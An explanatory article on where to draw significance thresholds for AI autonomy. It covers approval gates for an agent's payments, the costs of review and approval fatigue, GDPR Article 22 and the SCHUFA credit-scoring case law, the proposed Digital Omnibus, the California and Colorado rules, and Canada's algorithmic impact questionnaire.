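# Drawing the line between routine and consequential tasks when granting AI systems autonomy

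## Significance thresholds and what happens when a task crosses one

Many laws and software designs let an AI system handle routine tasks alone but require a person's involvement, or some extra safeguard, for consequential ones. For example, a company might give an office assistant built on a language model access to its mailbox and a bank account. The assistant may sort incoming email without asking anyone, but before it sends a payment, it must show an employee the payee and the amount and wait for approval.

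Such an assistant is an agent, an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. Each use of a tool is a tool call, and developers usually log and check an agent's work call by call. Moving a message to a folder is one tool call, and a bank transfer is another. A significance threshold separates the two. It is the line above which a decision or action counts as consequential, so that nobody may leave it to the system on ordinary terms. To apply the threshold, someone has to write the criterion that puts payments above it, something has to sort each call, and the employee has to read the request and answer it. This whole arrangement is called a gate.

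Payments count as consequential partly because of the sums involved and partly because they are hard to reverse. Reversibility covers whether someone can undo an action, how quickly, and at what cost. Once somebody notices a misfiled invoice, they can move it to the right folder with one click, but a transfer to a fraudster's account may be unrecoverable by the same afternoon.

### Why draw a line at all

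A simple calculation shows why a threshold is appealing. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if the error stands, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches it, and *c* the cost of one review. Reviewing the action is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* exceeds *c*.

Suppose, hypothetically, that reviewing one of an AI assistant's actions costs a company €2 of an employee's time, and that an attentive employee catches 90% of errors. If the assistant misfiles 2% of emails and each mistake costs €1, reviewing an email prevents an average loss of less than two cents, so the company spends over a hundred times what it gains. If 0.5% of payments are wrong and each error costs €5,000, reviewing a payment prevents an average loss of €22.50. Skipping that review saves €2 but leaves an expected loss of €25 per payment. The company therefore does better by reviewing only payments than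 by reviewing everything or nothing.

Reviewing everything takes time, and it can also lower *d*, which depends on how much else the reviewer has to read. People who must approve hundreds of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, tend to stop looking at them, which is known as approval fatigue. Suppose this lowers the employee's catch rate from 90% to 5%. Reviewing a payment then saves €1.25, less than the review costs. Payments were the only task worth reviewing, and a rule that sends every email to the employee as well can take away that benefit.

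A gate depends on sorting actions correctly, and it can make two kinds of error. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of consequential actions that a check lets through as routine. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of routine actions that it stops as consequential. Because routine actions far outnumber consequential ones, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many unnecessary requests for approval. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 tool calls in a week, ten of them consequential, and the check has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It stops nine of the ten consequential calls and about 50 of the 990 routine ones. The employee therefore receives about 59 requests, of which nine deserve attention. Making the check stricter to catch the tenth consequential call will usually cause more false alarms.

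### Article 22 of the GDPR

Data-protection law had a threshold of this kind long before language models were given access to bank accounts. Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has "legal effects" for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule to a 1978 French law, which barred courts from basing assessments of human behaviour solely on automated processing, and to Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which widened the idea into a general right. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, kept that right and added explicit references to profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's traits or behaviour.

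The Court of Justice of the EU, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a dispute over a credit score, divided Article 22(1) into three cumulative conditions:

- There must be a decision, a word that the GDPR leaves undefined and that the court read broadly.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. A solely automated decision is one that no person has meaningfully weighed; a token human signature does not change its status.
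- The decision must have a legal effect, such as the cancellation of a contract or the refusal of a social benefit, or a similarly significant effect, meaning one of comparable weight.

Article 22's three conditions are cumulative, meaning that all of them must hold at once. A scoring model that rejects a loan application without anyone at the bank looking at it meets all three. If a loan officer genuinely considers the case and can overrule the score, the second condition fails. If the model only picks which advertisement a visitor sees, the third usually fails. When any condition fails, Article 22 does not apply, but the organisation still needs a lawful basis for using the data and must follow the GDPR's general principles, such as accuracy and data minimisation.

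Only the third condition is strictly a significance threshold. The second concerns who or what makes the decision. An organisation can keep a significant decision outside Article 22 by giving a person a real part in making it, or it can automate the decision fully and accept that Article 22 applies.

### What crossing the line triggers

In the EU, crossing the threshold triggers a ban with exceptions. Although Article 22 speaks of a "right", the Court of Justice found a "prohibition in principle" that applies whether or not the affected person invokes it, so an organisation cannot treat its customers' silence as permission.

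The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. An authorising law must itself contain suitable safeguards. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The decision may use sensitive categories of data, such as health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, and both cases require safeguards.

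An organisation whose automated decisions cross the threshold must also disclose that it makes them and give the people affected "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decisions' significance and expected consequences for them. According to Rijo, the Court of Justice held in February 2025 that this requires explaining the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit its claim to the competent authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer. In May 2025, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a compliant explanation.

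Under the contract and consent exceptions, the model may refuse the loan before a person reviews the decision, and the applicant may ask for human review afterwards. With the office assistant, by contrast, the employee has to approve the payment before any money moves. Late review is tolerable for a refused loan because the bank can still grant it next week, although the applicant may have lost the flat in the meantime. It would be close to useless for a transfer that nobody can recall.

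The United Kingdom still has special rules for significant automated decisions, but it has changed what those rules require. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. By Rijo's account, organisations may now make significant decisions by automated means as long as they provide safeguards, and stricter rules remain for decisions involving sensitive data. A British lender with a fully automated process therefore no longer first has to find an exception that applies.

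California's privacy regulator completed rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in July 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. A business that uses the technology for a significant decision must tell people, let them opt out, and give them access to information about its use. Much therefore depends on individuals reading the notice and acting on it. Under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, by contrast, the organisation must find its legal ground before the system decides anything, whether or not the person affected knows about the rule.

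Classifying a decision as significant can burden an organisation much more in the EU than in California. In the EU, the organisation may have to redesign the process or abandon full automation. In California, it has to give notice, offer a way to opt out and answer requests. Organisations therefore have a stronger incentive in the EU to argue that a decision falls below the threshold.

### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

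The EU's version may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws that would rewrite Article 22. The Commission's text no longer words the article as a right. Under it, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three cases that the present exceptions already cover. EDRi, a network of digital-rights campaigners, objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that this moves the provision away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

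The two versions are logically close, since "may … only where" still forbids everything outside the list. But the change of tone could matter in court, where judges have relied on the wording and purpose of the present article. The Commission's second amendment has a more obvious practical effect, because it would let an automated decision count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. Under the current wording, a rejected applicant can argue that the bank did not need to automate the refusal because its staff could have handled the application. The new wording would remove that argument and make the contract exception much easier to use.

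The member states have resisted the first change but accepted the substance of the second. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from the presidency of the Council of the EU in April, presents a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its "rights-based nature", as several governments had demanded. However, the accompanying recital, a paragraph that guides interpretation, adopts the relaxed reading of "necessary". The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the draft sent to member states' ambassadors in June, also restores the "right not to be subject" to such decisions.

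The ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a first attempt had failed. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports late changes concerning trade secrets and a study of the burden on small companies. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl expects a result in February. Heads of government had called for agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026, a deadline that can no longer be met. As of December 2026, none of this is law, and the version of Article 22 that has applied since 2018 remains in force.

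### The parts of a gate

Legislators wrote Article 22 to protect people from decisions made about them. A developer or an employer writes a rule like the office assistant's payment rule, and such a rule can cover any action, including deleting a database that contains no personal data. When a task crosses the threshold, the assistant has to pause, while a European lender has to show that an exception applies. But whoever sets either threshold has to settle the same four questions.

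One part of a threshold is its criterion, the property that makes a case consequential. Article 22 uses the effect on a person. The assistant's rule uses the type of action and might add an amount, which would let a €15 subscription through but stop a €15,000 invoice.

The criterion has to apply to some unit, which is a decision under the GDPR but usually a tool call for an agent. An agent may need forty tool calls to carry out what a lawyer would call one decision.

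The classifier is whoever or whatever sorts the units. Under the GDPR, the organisation makes the first judgement about its own system and must be able to defend it to a regulator or a court. In the assistant, a fixed software rule might sort the calls, or a second AI model might judge each one as it comes.

The last part is the check applied to cases above the line, such as the employee reading the payment request or bank staff reopening a refused application.

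## Defining a significant effect

The office assistant's payment rule is easy to apply because software can tell a bank transfer from an email. A law that protects people from automated decisions must identify the decisions that matter to the people affected, and lawmakers have done this in three ways. The EU and the United Kingdom use an open standard, a general phrase that organisations, regulators and courts apply case by case. California and Colorado list areas of life, such as housing and employment, in which automated decisions count as significant. Canada's federal government makes its departments answer a questionnaire and adds up the points.

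Three hypothetical decisions help to compare the results. An online shop's pricing software charges one customer €105 for a vacuum cleaner that others can buy for €100. A benefits system delays a €600 payment by two weeks. A recruitment program rejects a job application. Nobody reviews these decisions before they take effect.

### The open standard in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions with legal effects and decisions with similarly significant effects. Legal effects are fairly easy to recognise because they change someone's rights or legal status, as a refusal of citizenship does. Recognising a similarly significant effect requires judging how serious it is. The GDPR added the word "similarly" to the 1995 directive's "significantly", and the EU's data-protection authorities read the addition as calling for a comparison with legal effects.

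In joint guidelines for organisations, the authorities say a decision can have a significant effect if it significantly affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, has a prolonged or permanent impact, or, at the extreme, leads to exclusion or discrimination. The first criterion is nearly circular, since it repeats the word "significantly", and the authorities admit that precision is difficult. They rely largely on examples, such as decisions about eligibility for credit, access to health services and university admission, or decisions that deny someone a job.

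They also apply the standard to a doubtful case, targeted advertising. Most of it falls below the line. For example, a fashion retailer that aims an advertisement at women in the Brussels region aged 25 to 35 does not significantly affect them. But the answer can change with how intrusively the advertiser tracks people across websites and devices, what those people expect, how the advertisement reaches them, and whether the advertiser exploits a known vulnerability. If a lender repeatedly shows offers of high-interest loans that would hardly affect a wealthy reader to someone in financial difficulty, that person may sign up and fall further into debt.

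The UK kept the phrase "similarly significant effect" when it replaced its version of Article 22. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, lists nine things that an organisation in doubt should consider: the person's finances, employment, health, education, housing, access to essential services, reputation, behaviour and choices. An effect on any of these may or may not be significant.

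The ICO considers that a video service that recommends films based on viewing habits will typically not have a significant effect, but that a children's game that profiles its players and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing is likely to have one. The game's effect is significant because of how it changes children's behaviour, so a list of important institutions, such as banks and employers, would miss it.

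The draft is not yet settled UK policy. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (Freeths, *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, 2026), and the text was still a draft in June. The ICO has kept the previous version available and plans to withdraw it once the new one is final (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

UK law sets a narrower criterion for the police and other law-enforcement bodies, whose decisions are significant only if their legal or similarly significant effect is adverse. A police system that automatically decides not to fine a driver makes no significant decision under this criterion. Under the general rules, a council that automatically approves a claim for housing support makes a significant decision even though the effect is favourable. The narrower criterion avoids applying safeguards to favourable decisions,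 but an approval can also be wrong, for instance if it awards too little.

### Lists of domains in California and Colorado

California's rules ask which service or opportunity a decision concerns. As Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, report, a significant decision is one that results in the "provision or denial" of any of the following:

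- financial or lending services, including loans, bank accounts, money transfers and instalment plans
- housing
- education enrolment or opportunities, including admissions, diplomas and expulsions
- employment or independent contracting opportunities or compensation, including hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal and the allocation of work to employees
- healthcare services

A company can apply most of these rules without estimating how much a decision matters to anyone. The list includes refusing an instalment plan for headphones as well as refusing a mortgage. The rules make a few exceptions, including for all advertising and for software that grants or denies housing solely because a flat is vacant or a payment has gone through.

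The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that earlier drafts of the definition also included insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services. The agency removed these, along with the words "access to", which Francis and Gluck say could have covered a navigation app that directs someone to a hospital. The agency said it made all these cuts to simplify implementation for businesses "at this time". It did not argue that losing insurance hurts people less than losing a bank account, and it may revisit the cuts.

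Some critics still found the list too broad. CIPL (2025), an industry think tank, asked the regulator to limit it to decisions with "material adverse legal or economic effects". It wanted to remove the allocation of work, which it considered lower-risk, and to exclude routine administrative steps in payroll processing. The regulator made no further substantive changes after that round of comments.

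Colorado enacted a broad AI act in May 2024, which was due to take effect in February 2026. The state then postponed that date to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026, before the original act took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

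The Colorado General Assembly's replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers "consequential decisions" in seven domains: education, employment, the lease or purchase of homes, financial and lending services, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and public benefits. California's list does not include insurance or government services. The replacement drops legal services, which the 2024 act covered.

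Within these domains, a decision counts if it relates to someone's access to, eligibility for or selection for the service or opportunity, among other things. Under a separate clause, prices and other terms that differ between people count if they are reasonably likely to "materially limit, delay, effectively deny, or otherwise fundamentally alter" someone's access.

The act excludes "low-stakes or routine decisions" that do not materially influence matters such as eligibility, pricing or access. Its examples include routine scheduling, administrative routing, customer service triage and workflow management. The definition also excludes advertising, search, content moderation and fraud prevention.

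Colorado also has a second threshold, which depends on the decision's outcome. A company must give notice before it uses a covered system to influence any consequential decision, but it must explain the system's role only if the outcome is adverse, such as a denial or a material reduction in what someone receives. The explanation is due within 30 days, and the person can then ask for human review, which the company must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

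### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's rules bind federal departments rather than businesses, and apply to administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is covered even if it only assists an officer who makes the final decision. Unlike the definitions in California and Colorado, the questionnaire therefore determines how demanding the safeguards must be for systems that the rules already cover.

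A department must complete the questionnaire, called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before it puts a system into production. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* contains 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. It addresses effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, and it takes account of how long an effect lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. The answers produce a percentage, which places the project in one of four levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its 2024 edition, gives the following bands:

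| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Safeguards increase with the level. The Government of Canada (2025), for example, requires peer review from Level II upwards, by at least one expert at Levels II and III. When the directive behind the questionnaire took effect in 2019, it let a system decide alone at Levels I and II but required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. That puts the significance threshold for full automation between 50% and 51%.

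The score applies to the whole project. A system that handles 200,000 claims a year has one level, whether a particular claimant loses €10 or can no longer pay the rent. Under Article 22, by contrast, a claimant can argue about how the decision they received affects them.

### The three cases compared

The results are most consistent for the rejected job application and least consistent for the delayed benefit. The answers for the price and the benefit are interpretations of the rules, since none of the texts mentions these exact cases.

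| | EU and UK | California | Colorado | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner 5% dearer | Probably not significant | Not on the list | Not on the list | Outside the rules |
| Benefit two weeks late | Depends on the effect | Outside the rules | Arguable | Covered, perhaps at a low level |
| Job application rejected | Significant | Significant | Consequential | Covered only for federal jobs; level depends on the score |

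The EU authorities accept that personalised prices can have a significant effect, for example if they are so high that they effectively bar someone from a product. An extra €5 for a vacuum cleaner will rarely do that. The ICO mentions that dynamic pricing can affect people's choices, so a British shop should at least consider whether its prices have a significant effect, but it would probably conclude that such a small increase does not.

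In Colorado, whether a higher price counts as a significant effect depends more on what is being sold than on the percentage increase. If a landlord's software raises the rent offered to one applicant from $2,000 to $2,100 a month, the decision concerns housing, but the applicant would still have to show that the extra $1,200 a year was likely to materially limit their access to the flat, or to have a comparable effect. Someone at the limit of their budget might succeed. In California, a decision to grant or refuse the tenancy counts whatever the rent, but a rent increase alone fits less easily under "provision or denial".

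A two-week delay in paying a benefit is harder to classify. The EU authorities treat entitlement to a benefit, or denial of one, as a legal effect, and a delay is neither. It could still have a legal effect if the law fixed the payment date. Otherwise, the delay is significant only if it affected the claimant seriously enough, which depends on what they had to pay in those two weeks. The ICO's closest example is freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud, which it says can be a significant decision because it affects the customer's finances.

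California's rules apply to businesses, so they do not cover a public benefits office. But if a bank's software delayed the same €600, the case would concern a money transfer, which is on the list, even though the claimant would be equally short of money.

Colorado's statute lists public benefits, but the company running the system could argue that it had merely scheduled a payment. The claimant would answer that two weeks without money materially restricts access. Both could cite the statute, because it excludes routine scheduling only where the scheduling does not materially influence access.

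Canada's rules clearly cover benefits systems, but a short delay followed by full payment would tend to score low on duration and reversibility. A system connected with benefits does not always receive a high impact level. The Government of Canada's assessment of a machine-learning tool for Employment Insurance workload listed "None" under both staff training and approval to operate, though the government still had to explain the system in plain language.

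All the American and European texts cover recruitment, but their scope differs. California includes opportunities for independent contractors, while Colorado's employment domain covers only work that creates, or may create, a relationship between employer and employee. An automated rejection of a freelance translator can therefore be a significant decision in California but not in Colorado. Canada's rules do not apply to private employers, and a federal department that automated its hiring would have to complete the questionnaire to determine the level.

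### Effects that depend on the person

Two households might each wait two weeks for a €600 benefit payment. One has €3,000 in savings, pays its rent as usual and barely notices the delay. The other has €40 and owes €550 in rent on Friday, so it either misses the rent or borrows the money and pays €60 in fees. The benefits office made the same decision about both, and it probably does not know which household has savings.

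The office could ask everyone for a bank statement, but it would then be collecting sensitive financial information from thousands of people to identify the few who need protection. That is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, under which an organisation should use no more personal data than it needs.

The ICO says an organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it is confident that it can accurately separate the people who will experience significant effects from those who will not. This protects the household with €40, but it can be expensive. Suppose the office delays 10,000 payments, and 500 of the delays cause serious hardship. Applying the safeguards to everyone would produce a miss rate of zero but a false-alarm rate of 100%, because all 9,500 others would receive protection they did not need.

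A rough indicator, such as whether someone has previously requested an emergency advance, might do better. If it picks out 1,200 people, including 300 of the 500 in hardship, the false-alarm rate falls to about 9%. But the miss rate rises to 40%, and the 200 people it misses may include those who were too ashamed to ask for an advance. Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of a safeguard and the harm caused by missing someone. The office can afford to text all 10,000 people a warning of the delay, but it may not be able to afford to have a caseworker review each case.

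Organisations sometimes know who is vulnerable, as when a lender targets people in financial difficulty or a game company profiles children to find out what keeps them playing. The open standard deals well with these cases because the organisation's own targeting is evidence of the effect. Colorado excludes advertising and California excludes advertising to consumers, so the lender's targeting would not count in either state, but its later decision to grant the loan would.

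A law that lists the domains in which decisions count as significant is easier to apply because no one has to investigate individual circumstances. A hiring decision counts whether the applicant is desperate for work or already has two better offers. But such a law also protects some people who will hardly notice the decision, and it gives no protection to someone for whom a small decision outside the listed domains is disastrous.

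### Uncertainty and the role of courts

Article 22's standard is vague, but an organisation has to judge whether the article applies before launching a system, and a court may disagree years later. A benefits office that treats every delay as significant may pay for hundreds of unnecessary reviews, but if it wrongly treats delays as insignificant, it may find that it has been running a prohibited system.

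Defenders of open standards reply that courts make them workable case by case. Judges see the actual effects, while legislators have to predict them, and each ruling gives organisations something to compare their own systems with. Courts can also apply an old standard to a new product. For example, regulators could consider personalised rewards in games under the GDPR without any amendment to it.

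The argument is sound for frequent, serious disputes but weaker for borderline cases. The GDPR had applied for more than five years before the Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen*, and that dispute involved a refused loan, which the GDPR's recitals suggest is significant. The ruling gives little help in deciding whether a 5% surcharge or a two-week delay is significant.

Money also affects which cases reach a judge. A customer who has paid €5 too much has no reason to hire a lawyer, even if the shop has overcharged a million others, but someone who has lost a job does. Unless regulators or consumer groups take up the smaller cases, most rulings will be on cases where the answer was already fairly clear. Regulators' examples can clarify some of the smaller cases sooner, which is why the final version of the UK guidance matters.

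### What lists leave out and let in

A list offers more certainty than an open standard. A Californian landlord can read the definition before buying tenant-screening software and know that refusing an applicant will count as significant, without knowing the applicant's savings or predicting how a judge would rule. The list also makes the political choice visible, so anyone can see that California omitted insurance and can campaign to put it back.

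California's five categories provide that certainty by ignoring the size of the effect, so they include some minor decisions and omit some serious ones. They cover the refusal of the headphone buyer's instalment plan but not the refusal of an insurance policy that leaves a family unprotected. They can also omit decisions that arise with new products. For example, the makers of an AI companion might automatically end its relationship with a lonely user, who might suffer far more than the headphone buyer, and none of the five categories obviously covers that decision.

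Amending the list can correct such omissions, but only if legislators and regulators notice them and agree on a remedy. California reduced the number of categories in its list before adoption. The regulator may have been right to start with a narrower set that businesses could implement, but the boundary then partly reflects what was administratively convenient in 2025.

CIPL's proposed materiality threshold would remove some trivial cases, but it would also require companies to judge whether an effect is material, and that kind of judgment is what makes Article 22 uncertain. Colorado has accepted this tradeoff. Its law lists the domains it covers, but companies can still dispute what counts as "material" or "low-stakes". The EU's AI Act similarly combines listed high-risk uses with exemptions.

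This may be a reasonable compromise. In Colorado, a company selling vacuum cleaners can stop after reading the list, and only companies in the seven domains have to consider materiality. The delayed benefit shows where uncertainty remains. Someone harmed by a decision outside the domains still cannot use the act, however material the effect.

### The value judgements in a score

A scored questionnaire can combine several features of a decision, including some that lists leave out. It can distinguish a delay that ends in two weeks from a permanent exclusion and require stronger safeguards as the impact grows. But somebody has to decide how many points each feature is worth.

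Changing the weights in a questionnaire can change whether a person must make the final decision, even when nothing about the system or the people it affects has changed. Suppose a questionnaire has four questions, each worth zero to four points, and a benefits system scores three for its effect on income, three for health, one for duration and one for irreversibility. Its total is eight points out of 16, or 50%. In Canada's bands, this would be Level II, where the 2019 directive allowed full automation. If the designers double the weight of income and health, the same answers produce 14 points out of 24, or 58%. That is Level III, where a person must make the final decision.

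The choice of weights is a judgement about whether severe but temporary hardship should count as high impact, though a reader who sees only "50%" might take it for a measurement. Adding up points also lets a low score offset a high one, which the assessment's designers might not want if a system could cause a fatal interruption in someone's medical care. They could add a rule that a maximum score on health always leads to Level IV, but that too would be a value judgement.

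The defence of scoring is that every system of classification contains such judgements, and a questionnaire at least puts them where people can inspect them. A critic can change one weight and see which projects move to another level, which is much harder to do with a regulator's sense of what is "similarly significant". Officials filling in the questionnaire must also consider duration and reversibility before a system goes live, when the design is still easy to change.

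Canada requires some of this scrutiny. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish the final results of their assessment and to review it when a system's functions or scope change. But the World Privacy Forum (2024) notes that the process relies on self-assessment. Even perfectly chosen weights would give the wrong level if an official entered "easily reversible" for a missed rent payment that had already led to an eviction.

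## Which step in a process counts as the decision

Canada's questionnaire also covers systems that only assist an official, so a department seldom has to identify which step in its process was the decision. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation has to identify that step because one process can contain several that might qualify as a solely automated decision.

A preparatory step produces an output, such as a score, ranking or summary, that someone else uses to reach the final decision. But a step that looks preparatory can settle the outcome before that person sees anything. If preparatory steps never counted as decisions, an organisation could automate almost everything and avoid Article 22 by having a person take the last step.

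### A ranking that settles 900 applications

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Software ranks them and passes the top 100 to a recruiter, who reads each application carefully and invites ten people to an interview. Nobody opens the other 900 applications, and those applicants receive a standard rejection.

The employer can truthfully say that a person chose everyone it invited, and the recruiter did make a real decision about the 100 applicants. But the ranking was the decision for the other 900, because no later step could change their outcome.

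The recruiter can also correct only the mistake of ranking a weak applicant too high. If the software ranks a weak applicant 12th, the recruiter will probably notice. If it ranks 20 strong applicants below 100th place, reading the top 100 more slowly won't help them.

The software chose which applicants to reject, though the employer might argue that a manager made the decision by choosing to pass on 100 applications rather than 200. The manager set that number before anyone had applied and knew nothing about the applicants. The GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision, so the 900 have a strong case that Article 22 covers their rejections.

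Loans are harder to classify, because someone at the bank may look at every application, including those with poor scores.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice dealt with such a process in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates credit scores. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to predict whether that person will repay a loan.

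A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not reveal the factors it had used or their weights because it regarded them as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers decided whether to sign a contract.

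The data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22's three conditions in paragraphs 44 to 50 of its judgment. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. On the second condition, nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was a form of profiling and that the score was calculated automatically. For the third, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a consumer's application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. It concluded that the score played a "determining role" in the granting of credit, so producing the score was itself a decision.

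On this reasoning, the court had to ask whether the score was automated, but not whether the bank's refusal was. A loan officer's reading of the file matters only if it makes the bank rely less on the score.

The court was also worried about a gap in protection (paragraphs 61 to 63). If the bank's refusal alone counted as a decision, SCHUFA would escape Article 22 and not have to explain the logic behind its score. OQ could at best demand an explanation from the bank, which generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

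Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the existing provision regulated the use of scores but not their production. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

### How much reliance is enough

The Court of Justice set no numerical threshold for how much a lender must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. It required only that the lender draw "strongly" on the score or that the score play a "determining role". The closest it came to a number was its finding about refusals "in almost all cases", which described German banks and did not set a minimum for later claimants.

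Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 loan applications from people with low scores. The first departs from the score in 2% of cases, lending to 20 people and refusing 980. Those 980 are "almost all" of the applicants in any ordinary sense, and a court would probably find that the score was decisive. The second bank departs from the score in 30% of cases, lending to 300 people and refusing 700. Its lawyers would argue that the 300 loans prove its staff consider other things. A refused applicant's lawyer would reply that a low score still led to a refusal more than twice as often as to a loan.

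The rate of departure is also a poor measure of influence. Suppose the first bank's applicants mostly have very low incomes, and it would have refused 900 of them without seeing a score. The second bank's applicants have good incomes, and it would have refused only 100. Both banks still refuse all of these people after seeing the scores.

| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with low scores | 1,000 | 1,000 |
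| Refusals with the score | 980 | 700 |
| Refusals without the score | 900 | 100 |
| Refusals due to the score | 80 | 600 |

Staff at the first bank depart from the score much less often, but the score changes the outcome for far more applicants at the second. When staff rarely depart from the score, they may be copying it, or it may usually match what they would have concluded from the payslips. To find out which, the bank could have staff judge a sample of applications without the score and compare the results.

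No ruling sets a cut-off or settles which of these two measures applies. It is also unclear whether the bank's reliance on the score counts or the individual officer's. Even at a bank that often departs from the score, an officer may have refused a particular applicant because of the score alone.

### Proving reliance in the German courts

German courts have disagreed about whether to look at how lenders generally behave or at the individual refusal. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a survey of the case law written about two years after the SCHUFA ruling, the lower courts mostly looked at lenders' general behavior.

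In May 2024, the Leipzig Regional Court held that an abstract risk of decisive influence was enough. In March 2025, the Bamberg Regional Court inferred decisive influence from the score's commercial use and from letters from banks, and awarded the claimant €1,000.

A month later, in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025), the regional court presumed that a company that pays for scores relies on them decisively, unless the agency shows otherwise. According to PayTechLaw, the judges considered it highly unusual for an automated mass lender to approve a loan after a negative SCHUFA result, though they accepted that other factors might count for large loans. The court awarded the claimant, who had documented specific refusals, €3,000 for several violations. SCHUFA said it would appeal all three judgments.

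Higher regional courts demanded more evidence. OLG München (2025), the higher regional court in Munich, held that Article 22 does not protect people from the mere production of a score. Claimants have to show that a company's decision in their own case rested at least decisively on the score. Courts that take this view also point out that German banking and consumer law requires lenders to consider other factors, such as income and assets. How strictly those requirements bind providers of very small loans is disputed.

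In January 2026, the higher regional court in Bamberg (OLG Bamberg) went further in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts*, requiring an automated decision that takes legal effect directly, without a third party intervening on its own responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA ruling, in which a bank stood between the score and the applicant.

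Under the stricter approach, applicants need evidence that they rarely have. A bank's refusal letter may state only that the application failed its internal checks. The agency cannot see the bank's process either, so both parties to the lawsuit may be unaware of why the bank refused.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, addressed this problem on 21 October 2026. *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the court set aside four judgments against SCHUFA and sent the cases back for re-examination, so the company does not have to disclose anything more for now. The higher regional court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to reveal how it weighted its criteria, almost regardless of whether the score had harmed anyone. The federal judges held that people are entitled to this information only once a score has had real consequences for a contract.

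But they also made those consequences easier to prove. If SCHUFA sends a score and the company refuses the contract immediately afterwards, courts will presume that the score was the reason. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, compares this presumption to inferring lightning from thunder, and welcomes it because applicants no longer need a bank's internal documents. Hubrig objects to the other half of the judgment, which lets people examine the calculation only after they have lost the loan or the flat.

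The presumption should help most with fast, automated refusals. An applicant has a good case if a phone company requests their score and turns them down two minutes later. The presumption would probably help less if a bank asked for payslips, spoke to the applicant and refused three weeks later. It also doesn't determine how much reliance on the score is enough. SCHUFA might try to rebut the presumption by showing that the phone company accepts 30% of low scorers, and a court would then have to decide whether 30% is sufficient.

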